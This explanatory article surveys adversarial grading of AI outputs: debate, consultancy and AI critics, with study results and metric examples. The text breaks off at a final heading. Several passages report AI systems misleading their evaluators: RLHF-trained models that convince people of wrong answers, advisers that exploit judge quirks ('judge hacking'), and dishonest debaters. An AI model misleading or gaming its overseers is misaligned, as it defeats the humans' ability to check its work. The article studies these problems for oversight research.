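# Adversarial grading of AI outputs: how opposed evaluators are used and how reliable they are

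## What adversarial grading is and how its accuracy is measured

Adversarial grading is a way of checking an AI system's output by giving two or more evaluators opposed jobs. Typically, a critic looks for faults in the output, a defender argues that it is right, and a judge hears both and gives the verdict. Each may be a person or an AI model, and the defender is often the model that produced the output. Researchers study the method as a way to decide whether to accept a particular answer and as a source of scores for training models. Much of this research is part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check.

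*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) includes the full transcript of a dispute over a programming puzzle, which illustrates how adversarial grading works. Given a radius n, the program must print the smallest number of points to block on a grid of whole-number coordinates so that no path of unit steps leads from a point within distance n of the centre to a point further out. An AI model wrote a program that rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies the result by four. For n = 1, 2 and 3, this gives 4, 8 and 16, which match the examples in the problem. For n = 4, however, it prints 16, and the correct answer is 20.

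The same model, acting as critic, correctly called the program incorrect, but its argument was bad. It misquoted the code, claimed that the program just multiplied n by four, and offered n = 3 as a failing case, although the program gives the right result there. The defender replied that the critic had misunderstood the code. The judge, a smaller model, worked through five inputs, agreed that the critic had misread the program, and wrongly passed it with 99% confidence. None of the three tried n = 4. One of the judge's inputs was n = 10, for which the problem gives no answer, so the judge took its "expected" value from the program's own formula.

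### Why a single grader falls short

A judge deciding alone can grade easy material well, but is less reliable without the time or skill to check the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to assess each answer from a language model. They compared results from before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people rate highly. The training made the model more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

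AI judges have a similar bias. *OSReward* (2026) covers models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were failed runs that they passed. Accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 once runs went past 16 steps, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which were not enough to confirm that a long task was complete. A critic who saw the same screenshots would probably have done little better, so some of the errors come from missing evidence rather than poor judgment. Elasky and colleagues also mention known biases of AI judges towards answers in a certain position, long answers and their own output. A model in training can learn to exploit such errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

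An opponent is supposed to help the judge by finding faults for the judge to check. A judge may be unable to find a fault in a long program but able to check one that someone else has pointed out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) states the underlying assumption that recognising or criticising a correct answer is easier than producing one, and that when a criticism is itself hard to assess, a criticism of it can help. A lone adviser also faces no penalty for misleading the judge, whereas an opponent has reason to expose the deception. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal for AI debate on this hope. In their sense of "debate", two sides argue before a judge who decides. The word is also commonly used for several models discussing a question and then settling it by agreement or majority vote.

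### Design choices that recur

Because the aim is to supervise systems stronger than their supervisors, experimenters tend to have strong models argue and a weaker model or a non-expert person judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and non-experts and less capable models judged the arguments.

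Experimenters must also decide whether to assign the sides. Assigning them guarantees a disagreement but makes one party argue for something false. Khan and colleagues assigned sides, giving each of two models one of two candidate answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also examined "open debate", in which one model argues for the answer it would have picked itself and the other takes the opposite side. Elasky and colleagues went further and let the critic agree with the answer, in which case it wins if the answer is correct.

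The way evaluators are rewarded matters as much as their instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample the judge's verdict eight times. The solution's author receives the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest, so six votes out of eight give the author 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that persuades the judge to vote for a correct solution all eight times receives nothing, even if it was instructed to be honest.

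Experimenters also choose how much of the evidence the judge sees. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments). The judges never saw the story, only the arguments and any quotations that software could match to the text. Because of this information gap, higher accuracy could mean that the debaters helped the judge reason, or only that they supplied passages the judge lacked. Code and logic puzzles separate these explanations better, because the judge can read the whole problem and answer and needs help only with checking.

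Debates commonly last three rounds, though Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant loss of accuracy when they cut them to one. Length also needs to be controlled because AI judges favour longer texts. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, whether one side or two had written it. Within a round, evaluators may write without seeing each other's contribution (simultaneous review), or one may answer the other and so have the last word (sequential review). Evidence is mixed on whether having the last word sways judges.

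| Experiment | Judges | Sides | Judge's view of the evidence | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People and AI models | Experimenters assign them | Verified quotations only | Three simultaneous rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI models | Assigned; open debate in a second analysis | Text hidden in reading tasks, nothing hidden elsewhere | Three rounds, mostly simultaneous |
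| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | AI models | Author defends its answer; critic may agree | Full problem and answer | Critic's opening stance, then two simultaneous rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | AI model | Author defends its answer; reward favours attack | Full problem and answer | One critique, sometimes a rebuttal, in sequence |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People and AI models | Experimenters assign them | No source text withheld | Three simultaneous rounds |

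### Direct judging and consultancy

Suppose judges are right 76% of the time after a debate. Whether that is good depends on how accurate they are under two other conditions, direct judging and consultancy. In direct judging, the judge decides without hearing any arguments. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Experimenters normally run each consultancy question twice, once with the adviser arguing for the right answer and once for a wrong one.

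In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges without access to the story were right 60% of the time alone, 78% with one adviser who had read it, and 88% after a debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. Most of the humans' improvement over working alone came with the single adviser, while the AI judges gained little from an adviser and much more from a debate. Comparing debate only with direct judging would have hidden this difference, because that comparison combines the benefit of hearing from someone who has read the story with the benefit of hearing two sides.

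Using consultancy as the only baseline can make a protocol look more helpful than it is. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%, however capable the adviser is. A protocol can beat that score by misleading the judge less often, even if the judge would do just as well alone. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge could see all the evidence, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over deciding alone. Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as a weak baseline for this reason.

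Open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chose, is a more realistic test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person reviewing one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. Average accuracy can be misleading in this setting. The adviser in the 2024 study chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88% without catching any errors. The judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately on the questions the adviser got wrong, and on those open debate did much better.

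When the judge must accept or reject a single answer, each test condition adds something to the one before. Elasky and colleagues show the judge the answer alone, then with its author's defence, then with both a defence and a critic. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the critic's contribution, except that the critic also adds text and computation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) controls for this with "double consultancy", in which two advisers write independently and the judge reads both. If debate still does better, the extra advice cannot fully explain the difference. Carro and colleagues instead ask each judge for an opinion before the debate starts and use it as that judge's baseline.

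### Measuring the judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It works well enough when the judge chooses between two answers that are equally likely to be correct, so blind guessing yields 50%. But it is a poor measure when the judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time and most answers are right. As a hypothetical example, three judges each grade the same 100 answers, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. The first judge accepts every answer, the second has heard a critic, and the third has become suspicious of anything a critic questions.

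| | Accepts everything | With a critic | Very suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 by convention | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The first judge is 70% accurate but useless, because every wrong answer passes. Macro-F1 accounts for this by averaging separate F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for a class is twice the number of correctly identified members, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the errors. The judge with a critic scores 130/145, or 0.90, on right answers and 40/55, or 0.73, on wrong ones, for an average of 0.81. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.82 on right answers and zero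 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.41. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy would have rewarded judges who default to one verdict, and advisers tend to push judges towards agreement.

Matthews correlation measures how closely verdicts track the truth, from −1 (every verdict wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (every verdict right). The formula multiplies the counts of the two kinds of correct verdict, subtracts the product of the counts of the two kinds of error, and divides by the square root of the product of four totals: answers accepted, rejected, right and wrong. With the critic, that is (65 × 20 − 10 × 5) / √(75 × 25 × 70 × 30), or about 0.63. If a judge never rejects an answer, the formula divides by zero, and the result is usually set to 0 by convention. Kenton and colleagues used this measure in their 2026 training experiments because it falls when a judge drifts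 towards accepting or rejecting too much.

Which error matters more depends on how the verdicts are used, and these numbers don't measure that. A false acceptance means passing a wrong or harmful output, and a false alarm means flagging a sound one. When verdicts serve as training rewards, Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances worse, because they teach the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards, while a false alarm only withholds a deserved reward. But a programmer who must investigate 25 false alarms for every 30 real faults might prefer the middle judge.

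Papers use the term "false positive" in opposite ways. Wen and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that a person approved. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) uses it for a correct database query that a model flagged as defective. Elasky and colleagues use it both ways in different appendices. Papers also calculate percentages from different bases. The middle judge's 10 false acceptances are 10% of all answers, 33% of the wrong answers and 67% of the judge's errors. The 88% in *OSReward* is a share of errors, while Elasky and colleagues mostly count false acceptances as a share of all answers, so these figures cannot be compared directly.

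All of these measures also assume a reliable answer key. Elasky and colleagues had AI models review BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the models flagged problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests in 646 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both endpoints, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them but was scored as wrong because the programs failed the test.

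## Debates about a text the judge cannot read, 2018 to 2024

### The 2018 proposal and the pixel game

Research on AI debate began at OpenAI with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper proposed a game in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, agents trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because an opponent can expose their lies.

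Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare all the merits of both places, because the debaters focus on the point that decides the choice. An analogy with complexity theory gave the researchers further reason to hope that a weak judge could settle very hard questions this way.

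Language models could not hold such a conversation in 2018, and few AI systems knew more than the people supervising them. Irving and colleagues got around both problems by using images and hiding most of each image from the judge. The judge was a small classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six bright pixels picked at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing a bright pixel until the judge had six. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. A search program chose each pixel by playing out 10,000 continuations against the judge.

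The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the time. The judge chose among ten digits when working alone and only two in the debate, but this did not inflate the debate figures, because the liar won an image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The players made no arguments, so all of the improvement came from letting two opponents choose the pixels.

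The results also depended on the rules. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Liars who won usually claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules allowed players to reveal only bright pixels. Neither player could lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues considered this essential, since debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden.

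### Two null results

Researchers at New York University and elsewhere then tried the idea on written text. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In each experiment, they kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer to each question. Finding the right answer takes a careful reading of the story, so experimenters can make a judge less informed than the debaters by limiting or removing the judge's access to it.

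Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers in up to 500 characters and attach one to three short extracts from the story. The writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one, which is harder to defend. The judges were 194 crowd workers with 90 seconds to search the story. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both extracts and arguments. The other questions also showed that the extracts improved accuracy but adding the arguments did not. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers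 said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

In the first experiment, the writers had not seen each other's work, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, in which professional writers rebutted each argument. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% after also reading the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The share of wrong answers rose from about 17% to 21%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the payment scheme favoured abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers stayed between 13% and 14% with or without arguments.

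These comparisons were demanding because the judges who saw no arguments still had the story and the extracts, so the writers could add little except interpretation.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a positive result after hiding the story completely from the judge, recruiting stronger debaters and letting the judge take part. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. In the consultancy condition, the single adviser could write and quote twice as much. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

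The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who gives 90% to the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who gives 90% to the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real confidence and stopping once they were unlikely to learn much from another round.

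Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges with a single adviser would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start and ending the session. Advisers arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to extract decisive evidence that the adviser was hiding. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side overlooked useful evidence, which happened in 46% of the wrong verdicts.

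The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. In debates, GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as people did. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it advised them to choose the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

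The result for human debaters also needs some caution. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. They partly controlled for this. They also ran no separate test of direct judging. However, the judges' opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so the judges clearly learned a lot from what they read.

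### Debaters selected or trained to persuade

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. Reinforcement learning rewarded each debater according to how strongly the judge favoured its side, while the judge learned from the correct answers. During training, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw neither the story nor the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the wording of the options alone gave away some answers. Stronger debaters did not noticeably improve the judge's accuracy, which suggests that most of the gain came from training the judge.

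The largest improvements came in early 2024, when Khan and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over direct judging, for both human and AI judges. Julian Michael, who had led the human debates, told Quanta Magazine that models had finally become good enough at debating for results to show. It also helped to have the debater write 16 versions of its argument for each turn and have a model that could not see the story pick the most persuasive one. This method needs no answer key, so it could also work on questions nobody knows the answer to.

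To test how persuasiveness affects accuracy, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. They rated the debaters with the Elo system used in chess. The expected win rate of a debater rated E₁ against one rated E₂ is 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a debater with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time. Higher-rated debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, and judges were more accurate when two copies of a highly rated debater faced each other. But in separate tests with a single adviser, selection helped advisers with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and accuracy fell.

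Human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the verdicts on them were right. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. When human judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the honest debater had made a weak case, often by picking poor quotations.

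In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade instead of selecting its best attempts. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates and then argued against copies of itself. On each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's final confidence served as the score, and training made the higher-scoring speech more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, because the standard version agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time even though the adviser was right only half the time.

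Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions. Training single advisers similarly made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much text as before. The advisers became repetitive, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech was already in their first. The debaters' skills carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, much better than the advisers' did. This suggests the advisers had learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained with, a mild form of judge hacking.

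### What the quotations contributed

Arnesen and colleagues separated some of the possible causes of these gains by changing what the judge read.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| One adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One adviser for each answer, read together (double consultancy) | 75% |
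| Two debaters who can respond to each other | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. Seven of those points came from having a case for each answer and being able to compare them. Rebuttal added at most two points, and perhaps none, because the debaters were also trained differently from the advisers. Verdicts were equally accurate when debates were cut to one turn and the debaters could not reply to each other.

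One of their transcripts shows why the replies may have added so little. The debaters disagree about whether a family in a story is travelling together to colonise new planets as missionaries or to make money. One quotes a character's plan to build up a community and have many children, and the other quotes a grandfather's complaint about relatives waiting to inherit his fortune. In the second round, each accuses the other of misinterpreting the quotation, in almost identical words, and restates its own case. The debater arguing for money also cites a complaint about an unreliable vehicle as evidence of a bad investment. A judge who has not read the story can use the quotations, but not the exchange of accusations.

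Khan and colleagues tested the role of quotations more directly. AI judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when debaters could quote and argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. More rounds didn't improve accuracy, and weaker judges became less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on verified quotations, since without them a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

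The amount of quotation cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers quoted more per round than the two debaters did together. By the end, the advisers had revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet their judges were less accurate. It seems to matter who chooses the passages. An adviser defending a wrong answer leaves out the passage that disproves it, but an opponent in a debate quotes it. This benefit of having opposed sides resembles the one in the pixel game, and it depends on the judge being unable to see the evidence. A judge who can already read everything needs an opponent to find errors in reasoning, and there is little sign in the QuALITY experiments that the debaters did this.

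### Tasks with nothing hidden

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debates with and without an information gap between debaters and judge, using nine tasks of 128 questions each. Three tasks had the gap: QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and graduate-level science questions for which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation. The other six, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge, the same science questions without the explanation, and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models served as judges, ranging in strength from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

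The earlier findings held on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge. Every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or on its own. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than on its own. Every judge was still more accurate when given the article than when given a debate about it.

On the text tasks with nothing hidden, judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently better than when judging directly. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse with a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037), and for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). On the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant either. Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro because they think Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5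 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. That is reasonable, but the main evidence that debate helps a judge who can see everything is then a single result, out of several comparisons, with a p-value just under the usual 5% threshold.

They also read 24 debates from these tasks in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this. The other 12 were about misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit its answer.

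The models' training may explain some of this. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models much better for answering questions than for judging debates, and they suggest training judges for the task. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or reduced accuracy, and whether debaters spoke in turn or at the same time had no significant effect. More persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts, but the effect was weaker than Khan and colleagues had found and appeared mainly on the tasks with hidden text.

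After this, experimenters had to show that debate beat both consultancy and direct judging. Elasky and colleagues later tested this on programming and logic problems.

### Letting the adviser choose its answer

A few months earlier, Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, had raised a different objection to using a single adviser as a baseline, saying that nobody looking for the truth would have an expert argue for the wrong answer half the time. Roger proposed letting the adviser choose an answer and justify it, and rewarding it in training for how convincing the judge finds the justification. After training, the adviser's choice becomes the final answer.

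The method is meant to work even if the adviser would otherwise mislead. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, an adviser that seeks the highest reward will choose the right answer. The method fails on questions where the wrong answer is easier to defend.

Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate as well, because it is less sensitive to an erratic judge. In one of the post's models, the judge's impression of each argument is partly random, and the right answer's argument is only slightly more convincing on average. If the two averages are 0.1 standard deviations above and below zero, the right side of a debate makes the better impression only about 56% of the time. An adviser who cannot predict the random part does best by always choosing the answer with the higher average, and so is always right. The model assumes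 that putting two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is.

Some commenters disputed that assumption. One pointed out that plausible arguments can be written both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument alone but would have to compare them if shown both. The single-adviser tests by Khan and colleagues are also relevant, since selecting for persuasiveness mainly helped advisers with wrong answers. Roger read the same data differently. Advisers with right answers remained more convincing overall, and Roger expected their lead to grow on a log-odds scale, which suits a training reward better than win rates do.

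Another commenter, who had worked on the original experiments, defended assigning answers at random. With even odds, a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores no better than guessing, which makes it easier to measure what the judge learned. The commenter added that debaters could also choose their answers, so the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy is useful for working out how to improve debate, but not for deciding how best to use an untrusted expert.

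Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate by reusing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen itself. On tasks with hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy. On tasks without it, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate made judges more accurate only when the model had chosen the wrong answer, and it also led them to reject more of the model's correct answers.

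This method differed slightly from Roger's proposal. The adviser was not trained to persuade, so it defended the answer it thought correct rather than the one it expected to be easiest to persuade the judge to accept. The judge also gave the final answer, whereas Roger would have used the adviser's choice. Roger had estimated a 70% probability that a trained open adviser would beat debate on QuALITY. Arnesen and colleagues trained advisers later that year but assigned them the answers to defend, so that prediction remained untested.

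## AI critics that help reviewers find errors in answers, code and documents

The simplest kind of adversarial grading has one critic, no defender, and a reviewer who reads the criticism and gives the verdict. The reviewer can usually see everything the critic sees, unlike most judges in the QuALITY debates.

### Critics for summaries and code

OpenAI researchers ran two early experiments of this kind. In the first, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to imitate people's critiques of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary describes a story about a king as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrects the setting to a video game. The model had to criticize every summary, even a perfect one.

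Reviewers listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries were written by the model, by people doing their best, or by the same people deliberately hiding a flaw. With the critiques, reviewers found about 50% more faults, most of them minor. They found faults in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

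Those figures could mean that reviewers accepted bad criticisms. The deliberately misleading summaries provided a check, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The writers considered a similar share of the criticisms valid whether reviewers had help (71%) or not (73%). But reviewers made more criticisms with help, and the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. All these summaries contained a flaw, so the check could not measure how often a critic would persuade a reviewer that a sound summary was flawed.

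Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as models grew. A critic may therefore detect a problem that it doesn't describe.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT on programming answers from ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and reinforcement learning rewarded CriticGPT for critiques likely to earn high ratings, rather than for persuading a judge.

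CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. This matters because a critic that finds fewer errors than the reviewer has little to add. On ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT raised trivial complaints and described nonexistent bugs much more often than people did.

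Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. These reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of people working alone. At a given rate of invented bugs, contractors using CriticGPT were more thorough than any version of the critic alone.

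McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who was given the critique found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques found one in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. It does show that the critic could identify answers worth reviewing again.

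### Errors caught and false alarms

CriticGPT can catch more errors when its search procedure favors critiques that flag more passages. For each answer, the procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of r + λn, where r is the predicted rating, n is the number of passages the critique flags, and λ is a bonus per flagged passage that the researchers choose. Suppose one critique flags three passages and has a predicted rating of 2.0, and another flags six and has a rating of 1.4. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the procedure keeps the first critique. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.9 and 3.2, so it keeps the second. Raising λ made CriticGPT's reviews more thorough, but they also flagged more nonexistent problems. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT.

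A critic can find more faults either by flagging problems on weaker evidence, which also produces more false alarms, or by getting better at telling faulty work from sound work. The detection rate alone does not show which of these happened.

False complaints can make a checking system unusable. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a method for finding security flaws with AI, gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

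In July 2025 Scale, a company that sells training data to AI developers, described a "solve-then-debate" checker for expert-level answers. Two models solve the problem independently. If they disagree with each other or with the answer under review, they debate over several rounds, and a third model decides whether the answer and its reasoning are correct. Neither debater has to argue against the answer, so both can agree that it is right.

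Scale compared the checker with a single call to one reasoning model at its largest thinking budget. On the company's most advanced dataset, the checker caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for the single call. This result came from fairly small open models. With stronger closed models on public problems, the improvement was at most 35 percentage points. The checker also wrongly flagged more correct answers, by 29 points on average. Scale considers that worthwhile because its priority is to keep wrong answers from reaching customers.

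Half of the answers in Scale's tests were wrong, so the tests may understate how many correct answers the checker would flag for each error it caught in use. In the company's production process, final reviewers had been flagging about 9% of answers. If 90 out of 1,000 answers were wrong and the same changes in rates applied, the checker would catch about 53 more wrong answers and flag about 260 more correct ones. Scale says the share flagged at final review fell from 9% to 1% after it added the checker, but it was reporting on its own product. It also gave no results for two models that solve the problem without debating, so the improvement may come largely from having two independent solutions to compare with the answer.

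*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 597 clinical notes, 311 of which contained a medical error that experts had planted. Two AI "experts" examine each note, one using material from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other from WebMD. The arrangement resembles a prosecutor-and-defender panel, but neither expert has to attack the note, and both start by presuming it is correct. If they disagree about whether there is an error or which term is wrong, each replies once to the other's argument. A judge then decides from the arguments and the reference material without seeing the note. Finally, fixed rules can overturn a finding of error, for instance when neither expert has named both a wrong term and its replacement.

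The table gives the results for GPT-4o when prompted with a few worked examples. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the precision and recall that You and colleagues report.

| System | Faulty notes flagged | Sound notes flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic material | 28% | 11% | 57.3% |
| One model with WebMD material | 30% | 9% | 59.0% |
| Debate without reference material | 80% | 70% | 55.9% |
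| BLUEmed | 64% | 25% | 69.1% |

The first three systems are almost equally accurate, and none is much more accurate than flagging every note, which would score 52%. But the single models miss most of the errors, while the debate without reference material wrongly flags most of the correct notes. BLUEmed catches fewer errors than that debate but raises far fewer false alarms. The researchers did not test one model with both sets of material, or BLUEmed without its final rules, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to the debate. They see the system as an aid to clinicians rather than a replacement.

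The balance between catching errors and raising false alarms also did not hold when the model changed. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of GPT-4o, adding the worked examples raised error detection from 63% to 83%, but the share of correct notes wrongly flagged rose from about a quarter to more than three quarters.

### Why tests of critics need clean copies

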